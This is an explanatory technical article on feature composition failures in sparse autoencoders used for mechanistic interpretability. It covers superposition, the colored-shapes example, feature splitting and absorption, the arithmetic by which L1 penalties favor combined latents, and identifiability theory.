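# Feature composition failures in sparse dictionary learning

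## Sparse dictionaries and what a composed feature is

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods that describe a signal as a sum of a few elements from a large learned set, the dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain how neural networks compute, use it to break down the internal activity of language models. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network, and hope that each element of its dictionary will match one concept that the language model represents. Feature composition is one way this can fail: an element stands for a combination, such as "blue square", while "blue" and "square" may have no elements of their own.

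Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) found that elements of a large dictionary often break down into simpler ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues instead that larger dictionaries recover a growing number of basic features if the sparsity level is appropriate. Both positions rest on assumptions about how a network stores concepts.

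### Concepts as directions

When a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of a word). This list is the activation vector, and it marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature of the input corresponds to a direction in that space. An input that contains several features then has an activation vector of the form

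$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M,$$

where $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ is the strength with which it is present. How the network gets from the text to the strengths can be as complicated as one likes; only the step from the strengths to the vector is a plain sum. A well-known piece of evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen".

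Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a headline about Novak Djokovic overwhelming Rafael Nadal for the Wimbledon title. A good representation of the headline should encode that the text is about tennis, that it mentions both players, that the match was a final in England, and that the win was decisive. Thousands of other concepts are irrelevant to the headline, so the representation is sparse, meaning that nearly all of the $z_i$ are zero.

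Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates a weak version of the hypothesis, in which networks represent many things as directions, from a strong version, in which they represent things only as directions. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative. Composition failure requires the weak version but not the strong one, because "blue" and "square" must each have a direction in the network before a dictionary can wrongly merge them.

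There are far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. Networks seem to handle this through superposition, storing more features than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a very small network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, but they interfered with one another, so one active feature looked like faint activity in its neighbors. The network can filter out small amounts of interference with a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Interference also stays low because rare features are seldom active at the same time.

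Superposition would also explain why single neurons make poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If concepts lie along directions that involve many neurons, researchers have to search for the directions themselves.

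### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Bricken and colleagues carried out this search on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in the layer of interest. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries that ranged from 512 to 131,072 directions. Their SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $f$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big).$$

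Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from $f$:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Each index $i$ refers to one latent, a learned unit of the dictionary. The number $f_i$ is the latent's activation value, and the vector $d_i$, a column of the decoder's weight matrix $W_d$, is its decoder direction. A latent is active on an input if $f_i > 0$. Much of the literature also calls latents "features", but *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reserves "feature" for a concept the model operates on and "latent" for a direction the SAE has learned. The distinction matters here because composition failure is a mismatch between the two.

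Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over the data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute activation values, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error to trade for a smaller sum. Sparsity makes the problem solvable. If a dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector as a sum, and requiring the sum to be sparse narrows them down.

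Bricken and colleagues also fix the length of every decoder direction at one. Without this constraint, an SAE could double the length of a decoder direction and halve the matching activation value, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged but halve that latent's contribution to the penalty. Training could keep shrinking the penalty this way, almost to nothing, without making the activations any sparser.

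The L1 penalty is a proxy for L0, the number of active latents. Researchers want a small L0, but it changes in jumps and so gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. L1 does provide a slope, but Leask and colleagues describe how it also shrinks all activation values, including those of latents that should be active, which worsens the reconstruction. TopK avoids this by replacing the penalty with a fixed limit. It keeps the $k$ largest latent activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. However, a simple input then gets as many latents as a complicated one. A variant named BatchTopK relaxes this by setting the limit for a whole batch of inputs instead of for each input.

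In both designs, the objective measures only how well the sum matches the activation vector and how few (or how small) the contributions are. If two dictionaries reconstruct equally well, the objective does not favor either one for having latents that correspond to the network's own features.

### Six latents or nine

The standard illustration uses colored shapes. Smith proposed it in 2024, and Leask and colleagues turned it into a diagram. Suppose a network represents three colors (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle), and every input shows one shape in one color. The network has six features, and the activation vector for a blue square is $a_{\text{blue}} + a_{\text{square}}$.

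A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each feature. Two of them are active on every input, so L0 is 2. A larger SAE might instead learn nine latents, one for each pairing of a color with a shape. The decoder direction of the "blue square" latent would point midway between "blue" and "square", and this latent could reconstruct the whole vector on its own, so L0 is 1. If the color and the shape are always present in equal strength, both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the nine-latent dictionary is sparser, so a sparsity penalty can favor it. If an input were strongly blue and only weakly square, it would lie off the midway direction, and the "blue square" latent alone would leave an error.

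The drawback of the nine-latent dictionary is its size, which grows quickly as attributes are added. Adding a third attribute with three values, such as small, medium and large, raises the number of separate latents from six to nine and the number of combined latents from nine to 27. Only a wide dictionary might have room for that many. Smith cites an extreme case from Leo Gao, a researcher who worked on SAEs at OpenAI, in which a dictionary is wide enough to hold one latent for every data point. Such a dictionary would be extremely sparse and would explain nothing. Smith compares it to the naming scheme of a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story, who gives every natural number its own proper name and cannot see why this is the opposite of a number system.

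There is also pressure against composing features. Peng and colleagues imagine a person with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word keeps descriptions short until the person has to describe a tree standing alone. They then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk part of the first. The vocabulary is now as large as it would have been with "tree" and "sidewalk", but describing a lone tree takes two words instead of one. The colored shapes example lacks this pressure because no input shows a color without a shape. Whether composed features are favored therefore depends in large part on how often the parts occur alone.

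### Composition and superposition as ways to store objects

Colored shapes have a longer history in this debate. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note, borrows them from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on coding in the brain. Thorpe described four ways in which a set of on-off neurons could represent colored shapes:

- In a local code, each neuron stands for one pairing, such as "red circle", and one neuron is active at a time.
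- In a semi-local code, some neurons stand for colors and others for shapes. A green square activates "green" and "square".
- In a semi-distributed code, colors and shapes remain separate, but each takes a pattern of neurons. Neurons A and B together might mean green, and D and E together might mean square.
- In a highly distributed code, every pairing has an arbitrary pattern over all the neurons, so four neurons are enough for 16 pairings.

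Olah argues that these codes involve two different strategies and so don't fall on a single scale from least to most distributed. In composition, separate features combine to describe an object, as in the semi-local code. In superposition, many items share the same neurons, as in the highly distributed code, which treats each color-shape pair as a single item, just as the local code does. The semi-distributed code mixes the two strategies.

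The more freely features can combine, the fewer of them a network can represent with the same neurons. Four on-off neurons have 16 possible patterns. Four features that can occur in any combination use all 16, which leaves no room for a fifth. If only one item is ever present at a time, the same neurons can distinguish 16 items, although reading them out takes a nonlinear step. Real features probably fall between these extremes and combine only a few at a time, which is the case SAEs are built for. Many combinations then never occur, and a network can use the patterns they would have taken to store additional features.

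Olah also warns in the note that a linear probe can succeed even when the code has no feature for the property it predicts. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a labelled property from a weighted sum of activations. In the local code, a probe for "red" would succeed by adding up "red circle", "red square" and every other red pairing, but Olah does not think that such a code has a "red" feature. Likewise, in the nine-latent dictionary, the sum of the three "blue" pairings picks out blue objects without error, so a probe that can use many latents cannot reveal that the dictionary has no latent for blue. A probe restricted to one latent would do much worse. If all pairings are equally common, "blue square" alone finds a third of the blue objects.

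A code made of pairings also has an advantage over one with separate neurons for colors and shapes. A later neuron that reads such a local code can respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. No linear readout can do this with separate color and shape neurons, because the scores of a black circle and a white triangle always add up to the same total as those of a black triangle and a white circle, so no threshold separates the two pairs of objects. A unit that represents "black circle" might therefore be useful in the network's own computation.

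The term "composition" can confuse newcomers because it has two senses. In Olah's note, composition is a virtue of a representation, since it lets a reader understand many objects through a few parts. In most writing on SAEs, "feature composition" refers to the failure in which one latent combines the parts. But *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses the phrase in Olah's sense, for bird attributes such as "yellow head" and "yellow throat" that share one latent for "yellow" and differ in their other latents. Researchers hope for this kind of composition.

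### Composed latents and their neighbors

A composed latent represents a combination of two or more underlying features that can also occur separately. "Underlying features" are the directions used to build the activation vectors. Researchers know these directions when they generate artificial data, but in a language model the directions are hypothetical. Smith doubts that the world divides into simple concepts, and asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog".

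The words "can also occur apart" exclude features that always occur together. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on artificial data in which features always came in pairs, and reported the results in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. In their first data set, the two members of a pair also had equal strength. Readers objected that the pairs are the real features in such data, so an SAE that learned them had learned correctly. Anders, Neo and colleagues accepted this criticism of that data set. Peng and colleagues make the same point as a limit on their theory: if two features always occur together in the data, no method can disentangle them from it. "Blue square" is therefore a composed latent only relative to a network and a body of data in which blue things and square things also occur separately.

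Composed latents differ from polysemantic ones, which respond to any of several unrelated concepts. The neuron for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text is active when any one of these is present. A "blue square" latent is active only when the input is both blue and a square, so it stays at zero for a blue circle. Composed latents are hard to spot by eye because the inputs that activate them look coherent and suggest a clear label, while those that activate a polysemantic unit look unrelated.

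Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad latent in a smaller one. The smallest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A dictionary eight times as large had three: one responded mostly to letters, one mostly to digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. Splitting is not always an artifact. The latent for digits correctly made the model less likely to predict another digit, because the model's tokenizer would have merged two neighboring digits into one token. Splitting becomes a problem when the general concept disappears. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, although the general category may be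 the one that affects the model's behavior.

In feature absorption, the general latent remains in the dictionary but fails to activate on some inputs that have its feature. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent for female names in a dictionary that also has a latent for "Lily". "Lily" is a female name, so both latents should be active on it. But if the decoder direction of the "Lily" latent also includes the "female name" direction, that latent alone can represent both features, and the general latent ends up responding to female names except "Lily". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found such gaps in real dictionaries, with more of them in wider and sparser ones.

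Absorption resembles composition in that the "Lily" latent also carries two directions at once. They differ in how the concepts are related. "Lily" never occurs without "female name", but blue and square can each occur without the other. Absorption therefore leaves a recognizable general latent with exceptions, while composition can remove both general latents.

Splitting and composition are harder to tell apart. Bricken and colleagues found many latents for a token in a particular context, such as "the" in mathematical text, and one of their dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. The mathematical latent is a product of splitting when compared with a smaller dictionary that has one latent for "the". But it also fits the definition of a composition, because "the" occurs outside mathematics and mathematical text contains other words. Bricken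 and colleagues suggest that such latents may form a family with two parameters, a context and a token, and they report that features at one dictionary size can both split and merge at the next.

The choice of label reflects a disagreement about whether the broad or the narrow features are basic. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the narrow features may be the true ones, packed closely together in the network, and that a small dictionary summarizes them. They can support this by noting that the latent for "the" in general mathematical text makes words like "theorem" more likely, while a finer one for machine learning favors "dataset" and "classifier". Leask and colleagues regard the broad latents of small dictionaries as simpler parts and many of the narrow latents as combinations of them. Deciding between these readings requires knowing whether the network treats "the in mathematics"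 as something more than "the" plus "mathematics", which neither a latent's label nor the text that activates it can show.

A monitor that uses a composed latent to detect one concept will miss that concept when the one it usually occurs with is absent, and increasing the latent to steer a model will add both concepts. Even separate latents do not guarantee predictable steering. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that the decoder adds latents linearly, but later computation in the model can make their effects reinforce or suppress one another.

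## Theory: why a sparsity penalty can reward combined features

In the colored-shapes example, a wide dictionary has enough latents for every pairing, and the pairings are sparser than the separate features. Till (2024) argues in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that sparsity also favors combinations when latents are scarce. An L1 penalty can then favor a latent for a common combination over one for a rare feature, which leaves the rare feature out of the dictionary.

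### Three features, three latents

Till imagines a layer with three underlying features. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, in roughly fixed proportions, while feature 3 is much rarer. An SAE with three latents could learn one for each feature, which is what researchers want. An input with features 1 and 2 would then activate two latents.

The SAE might instead learn one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the two together. An input with features 1 and 2 then activates one latent instead of two. Feature 3 has no latent, so the SAE reconstructs it badly, and a researcher who inspects the dictionary won't find it. But if feature 3 is rare enough and the penalty is high enough, the gain in sparsity outweighs the extra error, and training favors the dictionary without feature 3.

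The saving depends on the encoder. An input with both features has a component along each, so without further adjustment all three latents would be active and the SAE would save nothing. Till notes that the encoder needs thresholds and inhibitory (negative) weights to prevent this. Readers of the post worked out an example in which each feature always has strength 1 when present. The latent for feature 1 alone can have a weight of +1 on feature 1 and −1 on feature 2, which cancel when both are present. The latent for the pair can add the two strengths and subtract enough to stay at zero when only one feature is present.

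Till gives no numbers, but the loss function makes it easy to estimate how rare feature 3 has to be. Let the three features have orthogonal directions of length one, and let feature 3 always occur alone. When features 1 and 2 occur together, separate latents have activation values of 1 and 1, a total of 2. The combined latent has an activation value of $\sqrt{2}$, the length of the summed vector. The combination therefore saves $(2-\sqrt{2})\lambda$, or about $0.59\lambda$, each time the pair occurs. Each time feature 3 occurs, the SAE without a latent for it has a squared error of 1 but avoids a penalty of $\lambda$. If $p_{12}$ is the share of inputs with the pair and $p_3$ the share with feature 3, the combination wins when

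$$0.59\,\lambda\,p_{12} > (1-\lambda)\,p_3.$$

The pair has to be about 15 times as common as feature 3 when $\lambda = 0.1$, and about 170 times as common when $\lambda = 0.01$. These figures ignore the slight shrinkage of activation values under L1, which barely changes the ratios. Such ratios are plausible in text, where common words outnumber rare ones by far more.

### Weaker penalties and wider dictionaries

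Till considers two objections. One is that researchers could lower the penalty. The inequality partly supports this, because for any given $p_{12}$ and $p_3$, a small enough $\lambda$ makes it worthwhile to give feature 3 a latent. Till replies that a weak penalty also removes the reason to keep each feature in its own latent, so the latents may become polysemantic.

Till doubts that there is a sweet spot between the two dangers, and points out that Bricken and colleagues found feature splitting everywhere although they tried several penalties. This evidence is indirect, since it counts against a sweet spot only if the split latents are combinations. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) later reported a sweet spot for L0 in toy models. The SAEs mixed correlated features when L0 was too low or too high, and learned the correct features in between. The paper also concludes that L0 is too low in most SAEs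 in use. But real features differ widely in frequency, and a penalty weak enough to protect one rare feature may still be too strong for a rarer one.

If the dictionary has room for every combination, the strength of the sparsity penalty may not matter. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, uses a smaller version of the colored-shapes example, with two colors, two shapes and four latents. The post argues that adjusting the penalty would probably not help. Every input again has both a color and a shape, so a dictionary of pairings and a dictionary of separate features differ only in the sparsity term, which favors the pairings however small the penalty is.

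The other objection is that researchers could add latents. With a fourth latent, Till's SAE could represent features 1, 2 and 3 as well as the pair. Till replies that this works only while features 1 and 2 keep the same proportions. If the proportions vary, the SAE may use the fourth latent for another mixture of the two, such as one with more of feature 1, and feature 3 still has no latent. In a dictionary wide enough for all the common mixtures and all the rare features, the features would be hard to find among combinations with only slightly different meanings. Matching the number of latents to the number of features wouldn't solve the problem either, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, and the problem occurs in the three-latent example even though the numbers match. Peng and colleagues, however, argue that even an undersized dictionary can recover basic features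 if its sparsity level suits the data.

Till uses the same reasoning to explain feature splitting. Suppose a network has separate features for the token "the", for mathematical prose, for topology and for abstract algebra. A narrow SAE may have room only for the most common combination, "the" in mathematical prose. A wider one can add a latent for "the" in mathematical prose about topology and a similar one for abstract algebra. If all three features in the topology case have strength 1, representing them with three separate latents gives an L1 of 3. Using one latent for "the" in mathematical prose and another for topology reduces the L1 to 2.41, and using a single latent for all three reduces it to 1.73. The latents therefore become more specific as the dictionary grows, although the network's features haven't changed.

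As a remedy, Till proposes an additional penalty on similar decoder directions, but Anders, Neo and colleagues found that this did not help in their small toy model.

### When strengths vary, L1 and L0 disagree

In the calculations so far, both features had the same strength, and merging them lowered both L1 and L0. When the strengths vary, merging affects the two measures differently. Unless a source is cited, the figures from here on are original calculations that assume perfect reconstruction and ignore shrinkage.

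Take two orthogonal features of length one, with strengths $a$ and $b$. Latents on the axes, one per feature, have an L1 of $a + b$. The alternative is to put latents on the diagonals. One points halfway between the two features. The others are at right angles to it and add one feature while subtracting the other. Subtraction sounds odd, but in the toy model of Anders, Neo and colleagues opposite features lie in opposite directions, so subtracting one shape means adding the other and every diagonal is itself a pairing. If $a$ is larger than $b$, the diagonal latents have activation values of $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. Their sum is $\sqrt{2}\,a$, or in general

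$$\sqrt{2}\,\max(a, b).$$

Now let $a$ and $b$ vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The mean of $a + b$ is 1. The mean of the larger strength is 2/3, so the mean L1 on the diagonals is about 0.94. This is about 6% lower, even though the two features vary independently.

L0 doesn't favor the diagonals. An input lies exactly on a diagonal only if $a$ and $b$ are equal, which almost never happens, so both dictionaries need two active latents. An SAE fixed at two active latents per input would reconstruct this data equally well with either dictionary. The preference for the diagonals therefore comes from using L1 as a proxy for L0, not from sparsity itself.

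L1 behaves this way because it depends on a vector's direction relative to the dictionary. A vector's L1 equals its length if it points along a decoder direction, but is about 41% greater than its length if it lies midway between two orthogonal ones. When $a$ and $b$ fill a square, the longest vectors lie near the corner where both strengths are close to 1. The diagonal dictionary has a direction pointing toward that corner, so it lowers the total L1 of these long vectors more than it raises that of the shorter ones near the axes.

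A reader commenting on the post by Anders, Neo and colleagues had already made part of this argument. For features of equal strength, the reader gave L1 totals of $2A$ on the axes and $\sqrt{2}A$ on the diagonals. For features of independent strengths, the reader argued from principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, and took these to be the diagonals of the square. But a uniform square varies equally in every direction, so its principal components don't single out the diagonals the way the L1 penalty does.

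### Features that also occur alone

A feature that occurs alone lies on an axis, where the diagonal dictionary is at a disadvantage because it needs two latents to describe one feature. One of the two cancels the contribution of the absent feature, much like "nosidewalk" in Peng and colleagues' analogy. The table compares the two dictionaries.

| Input | Mean L1, separate latents | Mean L1, diagonal latents | L0, separate latents | L0, diagonal latents |
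|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, strength 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 1 |
| One feature, strength 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 2 |
| Both features, independent uniform strengths | 1 | 0.94 | 2 | 2 |
| One feature, uniform strength | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a share $q$ of the inputs contains both features and the rest contain only one. With independent uniform strengths, the diagonals have the lower mean L1 if

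$$0.94\,q + 0.71\,(1-q) < q + 0.5\,(1-q),$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 78%. L0 never favors the diagonals in this case, and a small share of inputs with a single feature is enough to make it favor the axes. With both strengths fixed at 1, the thresholds are lower: about 41% for L1 and 50% for L0.

Most pairs of concepts in text are probably far below these thresholds, since few pairs appear together in most of the places where either concept appears. L1 should then keep them separate, at least when the dictionaries being compared are similar in size. This agrees with more general theory. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that when examples tend to activate one coordinate at a time, the data single out the separate axes, and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions under which features are stable only if they can switch off separately.

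*A is for Absorption* describes a toy experiment with four orthogonal features of strength 1, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each, and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The arithmetic predicts this result, because the most common feature and any one of the others occur together in only about 4% of the inputs that contain either. It does not predict the result of Anders, Neo and colleagues, who found some combined latents even when only 25% of inputs contained both features. This may be because training stopped short of the best solution.

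The thresholds don't apply when one feature implies the other. In a second run, *A is for Absorption* made one of the rarer features occur only when the common one was present, and the SAE showed feature absorption. Merging the common feature's direction into the rarer feature's latent reduces L1 by 0.59, as does any other merger of two features at strength 1. But because the rarer feature never occurs alone, the merged latent can replace the rarer feature's original latent. The SAE needs no extra latent and reconstructs no input less sparsely than before, so a hierarchy favors merging much more than ordinary co-occurrence does. An appendix to the paper proves that absorption lowers the loss in this setup.

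### Many directions in one plane

A wider dictionary can keep both separate latents and add a combined one halfway between them. The combined latent then covers the strength that the two features share, and a separate latent covers the rest of the stronger one. With independent uniform strengths, the mean L1 falls from 1 to about 0.80. A feature that occurs alone still uses its own latent, so single-feature inputs incur no extra penalty and the 78% threshold disappears.

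Adding more directions between the two features lowers L1 further, but by less each time. The L1 of a perfect reconstruction can't be smaller than the length of the vector, which averages about 0.77 here. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves a general version of this effect. Under its assumptions, adding a suitable direction inside a space the dictionary already covers lowers the L1-regularized loss, even though the dictionary can't represent anything new.

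Extra width also allows combined latents to lower L0. For example, ten latents can be spaced ten degrees apart in the plane of two features, from one feature's axis to the other's. Every mixture of the two features then lies within five degrees of some latent. That latent alone can reconstruct the mixture with a squared error below 1% of the mixture's squared length, so L0 falls from 2 to about 1 with almost no loss of accuracy. In a TopK SAE, L0 is fixed, but combined latents can reduce the reconstruction error. If an input contains more features than the SAE may use latents, using one latent for two features leaves another latent free to represent a feature that would otherwise be left out.

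The encoder limits both effects, so a trained SAE achieves a smaller saving than the best possible one. To cover the shared strength exactly, the combined latent's activation would have to follow the smaller of the two strengths, and a single ReLU unit can't compute a minimum. When a commenter argued that an infinitely wide SAE could achieve perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity, Till replied that a one-layer encoder couldn't activate one of several closely spaced latents without also activating its neighbors, unless all inputs had the same magnitude.

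### The number of pairs

Combined latents also require a much larger dictionary. Two attributes with $n$ values each need $2n$ latents if they are represented separately, but $n^2$ if each pair of values has its own latent. With 100 values per attribute, that is 200 latents compared with 10,000.

If all $n^2$ pairs are equally common, each occurs in one input out of $n^2$, and a latent for it lowers the loss only on those inputs. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a pair has to be about 15 times as common as a missing feature before a latent for the pair lowers the loss more than a latent for the feature. With ten values per attribute, this requires the missing feature to occur in fewer than about one input in 1,500. With a hundred values, the limit is about one in 150,000. For most pairs, a latent would therefore lower the loss more if it represented any feature of ordinary frequency that still lacks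 one. The SAE also can't drop its latent for "blue" until it has a combined latent for blue with every shape.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) reaches a similar count for networks that themselves store a separate vector for each combination, so that $m$ features can give rise to $m^2$ vectors. The paper suggests that a dictionary might find "inspiring" and "architecture" but not "inspiring architecture", which could be too rare. The dictionary would then miss something that the network represents, whereas for an SAE trained on separate features, the same rarity protects against composed latents.

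Some pairs are much more common than others, so this protection against combined features is uneven. "The" appears often in mathematical prose, for example, even though the average pairing of a token with a topic is very rare. The number of possible pairs makes it unlikely that combined features replace the separate ones throughout a dictionary, but Till's argument still holds for the most common pairs.

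Pair latents also lose their L0 advantage when several values of an attribute are present at once. In a reply to a comment on their post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, the Apollo Research team considers two groups of nine features, with three active in each group. If every matching pair latent is active, the dictionary of 81 pairs has an L0 of 9, while the 18 separate latents have an L0 of 6. They conclude that a well-tuned SAE would learn the separate features. With one active feature per group, the pair dictionary has the lower L0 (1 versus 2), and with two per group, both dictionaries have an L0 of 4.

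This counterexample holds for L0 but not for L1. If all six features have strength 1, the separate latents have an L1 of 6, while the nine active pair latents can together represent the same features with an L1 of about 4.2. The Apollo team caution that the sparser dictionary may not be the one that matches the network. The network might use the 81 pairs because they are more convenient for its later computation, and an SAE trained on a single layer's activations couldn't detect this.

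## Theory: when separate features can be recovered

An SAE can reliably learn a network's own features only if their dictionary is identifiable, meaning that it is the only sparse dictionary that fits the data, apart from the order of its latents. The colored shapes do not meet this condition, because the six-latent and the nine-latent dictionary fit them equally well. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that many dictionaries can produce the same reconstruction, especially when they have more directions than the space has dimensions. Even with noise-free data, the true dictionary is identifiable only under strong assumptions.

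Two papers make such assumptions explicit and seem to disagree about what happens as a dictionary grows. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) concludes that the dictionary's features keep splitting indefinitely, while Peng and colleagues (2026) conclude that the dictionary recovers more of the network's separate features.

### Unique codes and restricted isometry

If the dictionary is known, a vector has at most one code with $k$ or fewer active latents when every set of $2k$ decoder directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Two different codes for the same vector would violate this condition, because their difference would be a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* expresses the condition as a spark larger than $2k$, where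 the spark is the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent. Computing the spark is NP-hard, so researchers usually rely on other conditions.

The restricted isometry property is one of these. In plain words, clearly different sparse codes must produce clearly different vectors. Peng and colleagues use only the lower half of the property. For a matrix $B$ whose columns are decoder directions of length one, they require

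$$\lVert Bv \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2$$

for every $v$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries, where $\gamma$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If two codes with $k$ active latents produce vectors that differ by $\varepsilon$, the codes themselves can differ by at most $\varepsilon/\gamma$. The property is compatible with superposition. Random directions have it with high probability even if their number grows exponentially with the dimension of the space.

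However, the restricted isometry assumption excludes some of the dictionaries that matter most here. Take a dictionary with perpendicular latents for "blue" and "square" and a third latent for "blue square" halfway between them. Adding the two separate directions and subtracting $\sqrt{2}$ times the combined one gives zero, so the property fails for any $k$ of 2 or more. It also fails for a fan of many latents in the plane of two features. An L1 penalty rewards both arrangements, as the earlier calculations showed, but a theorem that assumes restricted isometry does not apply to them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that it is poorly understood whether real SAEs learn dictionaries with unique codes. It also argues that the usual encoder, a single linear step followed by a simple nonlinearity, is too limited to find the codes that identifiability theorems assume.

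Finding the dictionary as well as the codes requires assumptions about the data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery for features so rare that an input almost never contains two of them, provided the dictionary is wide enough and no two feature directions form an acute angle. This result does not address composition, because inputs that combine features, such as blue squares, almost never occur in such data. The condition on angles is also restrictive because, as Dorrell notes, a space can hold at most twice as many such directions as it has dimensions.

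*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several features per input and an unknown total number of features. Its theorem requires, among other things, a limit on the number of features in each data point and at least as many data points as features. Under these conditions, it identifies essentially the smallest set of features that explains the data. This criterion tends to favor a short list of colors and shapes over a long list of color-shape pairs.

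### Which latents can coexist under an L1 penalty

Dorrell studies what must be true of any dictionary that minimizes the L1 loss, without assuming anything about how the data arose. He leaves out the encoder and lets each activation take whatever non-negative value gives the lowest loss. At an optimum, no small change to the activations can lower the loss, which restricts how latents can relate to one another.

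For a pair of latents $i$ and $j$, let $\bar f_j$ be the average activation of latent $j$ over all the data and $\theta_{ij}$ the angle between the two decoder directions. The condition is then

$$\min_{f_i = 0} \frac{f_j}{\bar f_j} \;\le\; 1 - \cos\theta_{ij} \;\le\; \max_{f_i = 0} \frac{f_j}{\bar f_j},$$

where the minimum and maximum run over the inputs on which latent $i$ is off. If the directions are perpendicular, the middle term is 1. Latent $j$ must then reach at least its overall average on some input where latent $i$ is off, and must be at or below that average on another. The full condition covers all latents together. For each latent $i$, the list of values $1 - \cos\theta_{ij}$ must be a weighted average of the lists of $f_j/\bar f_j$ found on inputs where $i$ is off. Geometrically, it must lie in their convex hull.

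The condition holds if the latents have what Dorrell calls range independence, meaning that when one latent is off, the others still vary over their whole range. Strongly correlated features can have this property, because the range depends on extreme cases, which a few inputs can supply. Suppose two perpendicular features occur together in 90% of inputs and alone in the rest, with strengths that vary uniformly between 0 and 1. Separate latents satisfy the condition, although by the earlier arithmetic diagonal latents have a lower mean L1 on these data. The condition rules out only improvements from small changes to the dictionary, so separate latents may be a local optimum that training never leaves, even if a very different dictionary has a lower loss.

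Hierarchies fail the test because "Labrador" is never active while "dog" is off, so the maximum on the right is zero. This forces $\cos\theta_{ij}$ to be 1, which would make the two latents identical. An L1-optimal dictionary therefore can't have one latent that is active only when another is. It can avoid this through feature splitting, with a latent for each breed and none for dogs in general, or through feature absorption, where the "dog" latent in effect means "dog, but not a Labrador". Dorrell regards absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

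To see whether trained SAEs satisfy the condition despite their simple encoders, Dorrell tested an SAE with 24,576 latents from layer 8 of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 small. On the kind of text used in training, none of 14 million pairs of sufficiently active latents violated the condition. Dorrell did find violations when running the SAE on German and French Wikipedia or on computer code. One latent that responded to foreign words in English text was active throughout French text, and some grammar latents then fired only while it was active. Whether two latents form a hierarchy therefore depends on the data as well as on the concepts. However, the test is easy to pass because a single input that activates the narrower latent but not the broader one can be enough.

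### The limit of a very wide dictionary

Dorrell also considers the case of unlimited latents. If two latents with different directions are active on the same data point, a new latent pointing straight at it can replace both. The reconstruction stays the same and the L1 falls, because a straight path to the point is shorter than one with a bend. The same step works for every data point, so giving each one its own latent is a global optimum.

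Data points can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray from the decoder's learned offset. Points within a distance $\lambda$ of this offset need no latent. With weak regularization, the offset settles at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. The number of rays that cover the data then determines how wide the dictionary can get before more latents stop lowering the loss.

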